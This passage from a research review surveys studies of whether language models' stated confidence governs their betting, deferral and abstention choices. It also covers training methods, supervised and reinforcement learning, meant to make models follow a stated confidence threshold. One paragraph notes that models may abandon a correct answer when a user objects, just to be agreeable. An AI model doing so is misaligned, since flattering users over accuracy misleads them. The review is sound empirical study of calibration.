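The researchers fitted the parameters on most of the cases and held out a fifth for prediction. For each held-out case, they estimated the belief z from the three likelihood replies alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood replies. The main measure was concordance, an extension of AUROC to replies with more than two values, on which guessing scores .5. Highly capable models scored between .8 and .95, and z explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their replies. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores tended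 to rise with a general index of capability.

For the best models, the reported probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other replies combined, a much closer link between stated belief and behaviour than Moon found in small models. But a reported probability can predict decisions without being an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues from tests of four models that reported confidence reflects whether a model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right.

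Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case a second hidden number, which could have captured a reluctance to commit on particular cases, separate from the belief. Neither this nor letting the curves take more flexible shapes improved the predictions much. This counts against a second influence that varies from case to case, but not against a caution cue that affects every case under a given prompt, because each prompt has its own α that would account for it.

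### Following the belief and following the number

A high concordance doesn't show that a model used the stated threshold. The researchers calculated concordance separately for each prompt and then averaged the results, so it measures whether the model answers yes to the cases it rates most likely, much as selectivity does for abstention. A model that treated thresholds of 5 and 33.3 per cent the same could still score .95.

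The fitted thresholds are the better evidence on this point. Smolin and Wilder plot them against the instructed thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's are closest to the instructed ones, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's. For the same stakes, the weaker models' thresholds also vary with whether the prompt describes a bet, a probability or the costs of errors. This variation largely disappears in the strongest models.

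This suggests that the model that reports .60 but refuses a bet at 2 to 1 may hold a fairly stable belief and set too high a bar for anything called a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that these aren't necessarily probabilities that the models compare with a stated number.

They also ran a stricter test with the earlier formula, which includes the instructed threshold, using one α and one β for all three wordings. They fitted the formula on two wordings and predicted decisions under the third, or fitted it on two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For the best models, the formula still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. That share should drop if a model's replies don't depend on the instructed threshold, because the formula would then predict too many or too few yes replies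 at some thresholds. Less capable models did much worse on this test than on the original one.

The betting prompts have the same structure as a quiz with a penalty, since accepting gains or loses points and declining earns 0. On these prompts, the strongest models did much of what the credence explanation requires. One belief predicted their choices, and the probability they needed before accepting changed with the stakes. Moon's models, by contrast, hardly changed how often they abstained when the threshold changed. Capability probably isn't the only reason for this difference. Each of the 16 betting prompts told the model to write out its reasoning first, so it could estimate a probability and then apply the rule in the same reply, whereas Moon's abstention line allowed only an answer or "I abstain".

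The results don't carry over directly to abstention under penalties. None of the 16 prompts lets a model withhold its own answer. The beliefs concern a patient, a player or an experiment described in the prompt, and a model could weigh that evidence well but judge poorly whether it remembers a fact correctly. The stakes are also low, corresponding to penalties of 0.05 to 0.5 points, while most of the quiz studies used penalties of 1 or more. A model that is reliable when the confidence threshold is 10 per cent may not be reliable when it is 90 per cent.

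There is also no placebo prompt. Changing the wording while keeping the stakes fixed is a partial substitute, and it moved the weaker models' thresholds. However, caution would make a doctor screen more patients and a gambler accept fewer bets, so if it caused the differences, the threshold for screening should be lower than instructed and the threshold for betting higher. The higher threshold for betting fits this prediction, but it also fits ordinary risk aversion.

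### Beliefs that form during the reply

If a model reasons before it replies, its belief may depend on how the reasoning happened to go. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases per domain. For each case, they had the model write five passages of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued each passage five times with a request for the probability, which gave 750 reports per model and domain.

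Typically, about half of the variation in a model's reports on the same case came from which passage it was continuing. In a related test, replies to one passage usually predicted other replies to that passage better than replies to a different passage did, though replies to a different passage still had some predictive value. The belief therefore seems to depend partly on the model and partly on the conversation.

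In penalty experiments, confidence measured in one conversation is only a rough guide to the credence behind an abstention in another. A weak correlation between measured confidence and abstention therefore doesn't prove that the model abstained without using its credence. Mentioning a penalty in the prompt may also lead the model to reason differently and so form a different credence, even if there is no general rule that credences fall as stakes rise.

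### Decisions that reveal more than the report

Yamin and colleagues did let models decline to decide. They used four diagnostic tasks, on structural heart disease, diabetes and the causes of fever and of crying in children, with 200 cases in each. In one conversation, the model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, so that the reported number couldn't influence the decision, it stated whether it felt able to make a diagnosis, and which one it would make if it had to. Saying it didn't feel able counted as deferring.

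The researchers trained one predictor of the patient's true condition on the report alone and another on the report and the choice together. If the report left nothing out, the two should predict equally well, but the second did better in all 16 combinations of model and task. The table shows how much the choice reduced the prediction error, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Reduction in error (%) | 95% interval |
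|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9 | 1.3 to 8.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2 | −1.2 to 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | −4.8 to 15.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 | 6.1 to 24.3 |

For Llama 4 Scout, then, the reported probability left out a lot. The gap is smaller for the other models, and for two of them the interval includes zero.

A gap like this can arise even when belief alone drives the decisions. Suppose a model's credence is .25 for some patients and .35 for others, it reports both as .30, and it diagnoses the condition only when its credence is above .30. Among patients with a report of .30, those it diagnoses will be ill more often than those it doesn't, although every decision followed from its credence. Correcting the reports for calibration can't remove this gap, because the correction treats all reports of .30 alike. Yamin and colleagues found that the gap remained after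 such a correction.

Smolin and Wilder applied a related test to the belief they inferred from all 16 replies, and found that in capable models the decisions added very little. This result is expected if a single report is a noisy reading of a steadier belief. But the inferred belief already uses the decision being tested, so part of the improvement comes from the method.

Yamin and colleagues also require choices to shift with the reported belief. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six there was no clear shift, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the choices moved in the wrong direction.

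Neither requirement detects caution, however. A model that defers more often on every case after a warning can still pass both, since its choices may depend on the reported belief in as orderly a way as before. The prompts also stated no payoffs, so the study can't show whether a penalty changes how often a model defers.

Yamin and colleagues varied the stakes of the report. When they told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, the reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as little as when the same prompt was repeated. Llama 4 Scout's changed much more. Neither a model that already reports its credence nor one that doesn't care about the score has a reason to change its report under this rule, so the steady reports are compatible with Herrmann and Levinstein's worry.

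The same study found that reported beliefs often broke the rules of probability. If a quarter of patients smoke, and the chance of illness is .40 for smokers and .20 for everyone else, the overall chance has to be .25. The models' reports were typically much less consistent than those of a standard statistical predictor trained on the true frequencies, and no model was best throughout. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one. On a strict definition, credences must obey the laws of probability, so even a number that predicts a model's choices well may not be a credence.

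### Bets and searches that don't match the confidence

Pal and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with models from 2024 and 2025. After the coin test, they took forecasting questions from the website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's confidence in an outcome, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet given their own confidence than betting nothing would have been.

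A model could reasonably revise its estimate after seeing the market's, which would explain bets of the wrong size but not bets on the wrong side. If a model starts at .60, the market is at .30 and the model moves to .45, it should still bet on the event, but bet less. Yet no model bet on the side its confidence favoured in more than 79 per cent of cases, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side.

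Choosing at random would match about half the time, so the GPT models must have been following some other rule. They may have bet on whichever outcome seemed more likely and ignored the price. A model with a credence of .20 in an event priced at .10 should bet that it will happen, but a model that backs the more likely outcome will bet that it won't. The coin test couldn't have exposed this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The direction of the models' bets had a correlation of about .9 between the linear and logarithmic versions, so something stable lay behind their choices, though it wasn't the confidence they had reported.

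The experiment closest to abstention used trivia questions. In one conversation, Pal and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its answer. In another, they asked the same question but offered a search tool that would reliably give a correct answer, to be used only if the model was unsure. They checked whether models searched less often as confidence rose, without assuming any particular threshold. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means searches followed confidence perfectly, most models scored above zero but well below 1. The score was about zero for Mistral Small's stated confidence and for Llama 3.1 8B's answer probabilities.

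Asking a model to search if unsure is much like asking it to abstain if unsure, so these scores show how loosely some models follow their confidence when the prompt states no penalty. The scores may understate how closely models follow their confidence, since a model's credence can differ in a second conversation.

In a third experiment, a simulated user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most likely to defend confident answers and revise doubtful ones, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models. A user's objection is some evidence of an error, and a model may also change its answer to be agreeable, so this test shows less about credence than the searches do.

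Across these experiments, models that were better at a task tended to act more consistently with their confidence (an average correlation of .51), but better calibration was only weakly related to this consistency (.17). If each correlation is based on only seven models, it would have to reach about .79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and nearly all are lower. The averages are therefore weak evidence against Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence rises with capability.

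Smolin and Wilder's main analysis fitted a separate threshold for each prompt, so a model that always demands better odds than it should still counts as predictable. Pal and colleagues instead compared each bet with the best one for the model's stated belief, so any misplaced threshold counted against the model. Wang and colleagues saw a similar split in RiskEval, where stated confidence was often informative but hardly affected whether models abstained.

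## What models trained to follow a threshold learn

Many of the models described so far had usable confidence but didn't apply the stated threshold to it. Training might teach them to apply it, but a model can get much of the same reward in easier ways. It can learn to decline nearly everything when a prompt mentions a threshold, or learn which questions are hard for language models in general and decline those. Either habit reduces errors. A model that compares the threshold with its own credence should also follow thresholds it wasn't trained on, even when the prompt is reworded.

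### Teaching by example

Moon trained the final version of OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, using the model's forced answer to each question and its recalibrated P(True), an estimate of the chance that the answer was right. In examples with a threshold of .5 or .9, the target reply was the forced answer if the estimate exceeded the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. In examples that had no rule or told the model never to abstain, the target was always an answer.

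Moon later trained a second version on four thresholds instead of two. The table gives the percentage coverage of both versions on 1,000 new questions. The last row shows Moon's external rule based on recalibrated P(True).

| Stated threshold | .3 | .4 | .5 | .6 | .7 | .75 | .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at .5 and .9 (average of three runs) | 17 | – | 31 | 4 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Trained at .3, .5, .7 and .9 (one run) | 64 | 54 | 27 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
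| External rule | 68 | 47 | 36 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 1 |

The two-threshold version answered fewer questions at .3 than at .5, the reverse of what any agent with fixed credences would do. At .75 it answered almost nothing, and it declined about 95 per cent of the questions that the untrained model got right with an estimate above .75. Moon suggests that the model failed to interpolate between its two training thresholds. The .9 threshold meant little more than "always abstain", since the target was an answer for only 3.3 per cent of the questions.

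When the prompt stated no rule, the trained model abstained about 7 percentage points less often than before, so training had not made it more cautious in general. Tests with other wordings suggest that it learned to abstain in response to one particular sentence. The table gives coverage in per cent, with the range over three runs for the two-threshold version.

| Wording | Untrained | Two thresholds | Four thresholds |
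|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording, t = .75 | 38 | 1 | 5 |
| Same, after "Keep your reply to a few words" | 97 | 93–94 | 93 |
| Wrong answers lose 1 point (t = .5) | 40 | 32–38 | 39 |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points (t = .75) | 42 | 32–39 | 40 |
| Wrong answers lose 4 points (t = .8) | 46 | 36–42 | 43 |

Asking for brevity almost completely undid the training. The untrained model was just as sensitive to that request, so the weakness already existed and the training failed to remove it. When the prompt gave the rule in points, both trained versions behaved much like the untrained model, and none of the three answered less as the penalty grew.

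### Whose mistakes the model learned from

Within the training wording, the four-threshold version behaved much like an agent with fixed credences. Its coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose, including at unseen thresholds, and its decisions broke nesting on only 0.1 per cent of questions, compared with 14.6 per cent for the two-threshold version. Its published scores also show how accurate the untrained model was when it had to answer the questions that the trained version stopped answering. The untrained model was right on about 33 per cent of those dropped between .3 and .5, 56 per cent of those dropped between .5 and .7, and 75 per cent of those dropped between .7 and .9. Each figure lies between the two thresholds, as it should for a calibrated agent.

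The four-threshold version still failed a test that Moon had set in advance. At each unseen threshold, its decisions agreed no better with the external rule for that threshold than with the rule for a neighbouring trained one. Moon notes that this tests how well the model learned its training rule, so a model could fail it while following the threshold in its own way. The four-threshold version also had 50 per cent more training examples, so the extra thresholds may not have caused the difference.

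The difficulty prior described earlier could also produce this pattern. Moon tested this on the two-threshold version by training another copy of OLMo 3 on labels from a different model. The prompts and the number of questions to answer at each threshold were the same, but the questions to answer were those on which the other model had the highest estimates.

Suppose OLMo 3 knows where a minor footballer was born and the other model doesn't. The question is then labeled "answer" in OLMo 3's own labels and "decline" in the other model's. If OLMo 3 can detect what it knows, its own labels should be easier to learn from and should lead to better choices on new questions. If it can only learn that questions about minor footballers are hard, it should learn roughly the same thing from either set of labels.

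The copy trained on its own labels was no better at choosing which questions to answer than the copy trained on the other model's labels. It also did no better than answering the questions that other models most often got right, though it beat a policy based on surface features such as the popularity of the subject. Following a rule fixed in advance, Moon calls what OLMo 3 learned a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge.

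The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. OLMo 3 answered only about 11 of the 1,000 questions at a threshold of .75, so there were few choices to compare. Two models trained on similar text will know many of the same facts, so only the questions on which they differ can test for self-knowledge. Moon reports no swapped-label control for the four-threshold version, which answered more questions.

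Qwen2.5-7B gave the opposite result. After the same two-threshold training, it scored +0.088 points per question on the penalty scale at the unseen threshold of .75, up from −0.054 before training. Its own labels also led to better choices than another model's, by about 0.020 points per question. This is only one training run, tested on 500 questions, but it shows that OLMo 3's failure isn't general. Qwen2.5 also had more examples of answering at .9 to learn from, since the target was an answer for 29 per cent of its training questions, about nine times OLMo 3's share.

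Moon also trained both models to report recalibrated P(True) as their stated confidence. Two of the three OLMo 3 versions then reported 29 per cent for nearly every answer. Qwen2.5 learned to vary its reports, and using an external threshold of .75 on them to decide when to abstain gave a score of +0.074. But the model did not act on these better reports when it decided for itself whether to abstain, and it scored −0.128, worse than before training.

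### A separate model for each penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, without any need for target replies. Mohamadi and colleagues used the penalty rule as the reward, deducting λ points for each error, and trained a separate model for each value of λ. Such a model never has to read the penalty, because the penalty stays the same throughout its training.

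The experiments began with Qwen3-1.7B and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 15 per cent wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2 per cent, and the models abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the harder ones. At a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

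With a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97 per cent of even the easy puzzles after about 80 steps of training. By step 300 it declined 10 per cent of the easy puzzles but still declined more than 95 per cent of the hard ones. So the model can become indiscriminately cautious before it learns to decline selectively, and a run that stopped early would have suggested that training had taught it only caution.

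Results on harder school mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B allow a rough calculation of what the models dropped. The figures are percentages of all replies.

| Training penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | .5 | 88 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 10 | .91 | 63 | 2.8 | 34 |

Assuming the models would all have given the same answers if they hadn't abstained, only about one in six of the answers withheld at a penalty of 1 would have been right, compared with about 88 per cent of the further answers withheld at a penalty of 10. Both figures are consistent with a calibrated agent. The models are therefore selective, and the penalty used in training moved their cut-off in the right direction. But Mohamadi and colleagues didn't swap labels between models, and a model could have learned to recognise complicated puzzles by their form.

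They also trained a single model on the mathematics problems, with a penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated in the prompt. Its replies changed in the right direction as the stated penalty rose, but only weakly, and it didn't match the separate models.

### Why a single model ignored the number

Jiayun Wu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that split the decision into three prompts, reported a clearer failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, states a random threshold t in each training prompt and scores replies by the penalty rule, so a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The model's error rate stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt stated, which they attributed to noise from training on many thresholds at once.

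*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation of the failure. Wu's group used a common training algorithm, GRPO, which has the model write several replies to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the replies' average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply.

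Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and the other four abstain. Each wrong answer scores −0.11 at a threshold of .1 and −9 at a threshold of .9. The table shows the resulting advantage of abstaining.

| | t = .1 | t = .9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +1 | +1 |
| Without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.06 | +4.5 |
| Without dividing, all rewards multiplied by 1 − t | +0.05 | +0.45 |

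Dividing by the standard deviation removes the only difference between the two thresholds. The same happens in any group with exactly two distinct rewards, and a group with one reward has advantages of zero. The threshold therefore affects training only through groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These were rare in He and colleagues' experiments and became rarer, and doubling the group size to 16 replies didn't help.

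The explanation is convincing for Explicit Risk Thresholding. He et al. reproduced the original failure, and when they put the division back into their own method, the response to the threshold disappeared there too. The explanation may not cover every earlier failure, because Mohamadi et al. used a version of GRPO without the division for their logic puzzles. If they also used it for the single model on mathematics, something else must have weakened that model's response.

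### A control with a constant penalty

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also used rewards that are not divided by 1 − t in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. They trained Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with thresholds of .60, .75 and .90 in the prompt. The reward was 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the penalty-scale rewards multiplied by 1 − t, so the ideal decisions are the same.

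The control model saw the same prompts, with the same varying thresholds, but its rewards always used a threshold of .75. It could learn to abstain and to be selective, but its rewards didn't teach it to follow the threshold in the prompt. The table shows coverage in per cent on 200 TriviaQA questions at four thresholds, of which only .75 appeared in training.

| | .65 | .75 | .85 | .95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
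| Untrained | 78.5 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Reward follows the stated threshold | 30.8 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 24.5 |
| Reward fixed at .75 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| Separate selector | 42.3 | 33.5 | 18.8 | 1.3 |

On the full test of 2,000 questions, raising the threshold from .65 to .85 reduced coverage by 2.03 points when the reward followed the threshold and by 2.23 points in the control, where it didn't. The small drop in coverage therefore isn't evidence that the reward taught the model to respond to the threshold.

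Training taught the model to be selective. Averaged over the .65 and .85 thresholds, the error rate among given answers fell from 42.9 per cent for the untrained model to 22.1 per cent for the model trained with a reward that followed the threshold. Assuming training didn't otherwise change its answers, about 46 per cent of those it dropped would have been right, compared with 78 per cent of those it kept. The model learned to drop the answers least likely to be right, but not to adjust how many it dropped when the threshold changed.

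The selector in the last row is a separately trained copy of the model that takes a question and a proposed answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. An external rule then compares the recalibrated estimate with the threshold, which is why coverage falls so steeply. At equal weight on .65 and .85, the selector answered 30.9 per cent of questions and got 14.5 per cent of those wrong, while a rule based on the original model's P(True) answered 20.2 per cent and got 23.0 per cent of those wrong. On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector still scored slightly worse than always abstaining. It had no swapped-label control either, so part of its gain may come from recognising hard questions.

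### What the new reward changed

He and colleagues call their own method RLEC and claim, "to our knowledge", the first successful training of a single model to follow stated confidence targets. They made two changes to the reward calculation. They dropped the division by the standard deviation, and they multiplied all rewards for a prompt by (1 − t)^b:

- correct: (1 − t)^b
- wrong: −t(1 − t)^(b − 1)
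- abstention: 0

If the probability of being right is q, the average reward for answering is (1 − t)^(b − 1) × (q − t). This is positive exactly when q exceeds t, so b changes the strength of the training signal but not the best decision. At b = 0, the penalty matches the one in Explicit Risk Thresholding, which reaches 9 points at t = .9 and can dominate training. At b = 1, no penalty exceeds 1 point, and the rewards match those Terven and colleagues used. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to tell thresholds apart and then trains more stably.

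When He and colleagues kept b at 1, the model abstained about equally at every threshold. That fits the weak response in Terven and colleagues' experiment, though RLEC's training also generated about a hundred times as many replies.

With the full schedule, the stated threshold had a clear effect. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent between thresholds of .1 and .9, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still below the highest target of 90. He and colleagues' reproduction of Explicit Risk Thresholding stayed nearly flat across thresholds. They ran each training configuration only once, so the size of the effect could differ in another run.

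RLEC's claim to be first depends on what counts as success. Moon's four-threshold model, also from 2026, followed the stated threshold closely when prompts used the wording from its training. But it learned from target replies, whereas RLEC learned from rewards alone and on a much wider range of questions.

### How far the RLEC result reaches

RLEC's training prompts included every threshold from 0 to .90 in steps of .01, so the main tests used no unseen thresholds. Only a test on AIME, a school mathematics competition, went higher, to .95. Abstention kept rising smoothly, without the reversals that Moon saw between training thresholds. But those five new values are just above the training range, so they are a much easier test than a gap from .5 to .9.

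He et al. used the same wording for the threshold in training and testing. The prompt tells the model to work through the problem, assess its confidence, and answer only if it is at least t confident. They did not try paraphrasing it, asking for brevity, or stating the threshold in points. Moon's four-threshold model also looked well behaved until Moon changed the wording, so RLEC may have learned to respond only to this wording. The prompt doesn't mention a penalty, so it is unclear whether RLEC would respond to "a wrong answer loses 3 points".

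The tests of which answers the model dropped provide better evidence. As the threshold rose on AIME, the model dropped wrong answers much faster than right ones. He and colleagues also compared RLEC with a model trained to report calibrated confidence, whose answers an external rule then filtered. When both 30-billion-parameter models answered the same share of questions, they made errors at about the same rate. RLEC therefore chose which questions to decline about as well as the external rule did using trained confidence reports.

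Much of RLEC's gain didn't depend on following the threshold. He et al. score each decision with the b = 1 rewards and average over thresholds from 0 to .9. The 4-billion-parameter model scored .167 after ordinary training, .198 with b fixed at 1, and .214 with the full method. So a model that treated all thresholds alike achieved about two-thirds of the improvement.

Some of the abstentions may not require self-knowledge. Half of the training questions came from a version of HotpotQA in which some prompts lack one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, and a model can learn to notice a missing paragraph without judging its own memory. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests memory directly, the 30-billion-parameter model declined far more often than it did after ordinary training. But its average shortfall from the targets, .368, implies that only about 9 per cent of the answers it gave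 were right, against 8.3 per cent when it had to answer everything. It therefore withheld right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. The smaller model improved slightly more, from roughly 5 to 8 per cent.

An experiment with longer replies gives some evidence that the abstentions depend on the model's own ability. When He and colleagues raised the limit on reply length from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in both training and testing, the larger model's forced accuracy on AIME rose from 27 to 39 per cent. Its accuracy also rose on a separate set of mathematics problems, where it abstained less at a threshold of .9. A fixed idea of which problems are hard for language models wouldn't have made it abstain less, but the model could also have learned from its rewards how often it solves each kind of problem.

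He and colleagues measured coverage and accuracy over whole benchmarks, and they state that their analysis doesn't assume one underlying confidence for each question. They didn't report whether RLEC also declined at .7 the questions it declined at .5. They also didn't train a version on rewards from another model's answers, which would test whether RLEC learned about its own answers or about the questions.
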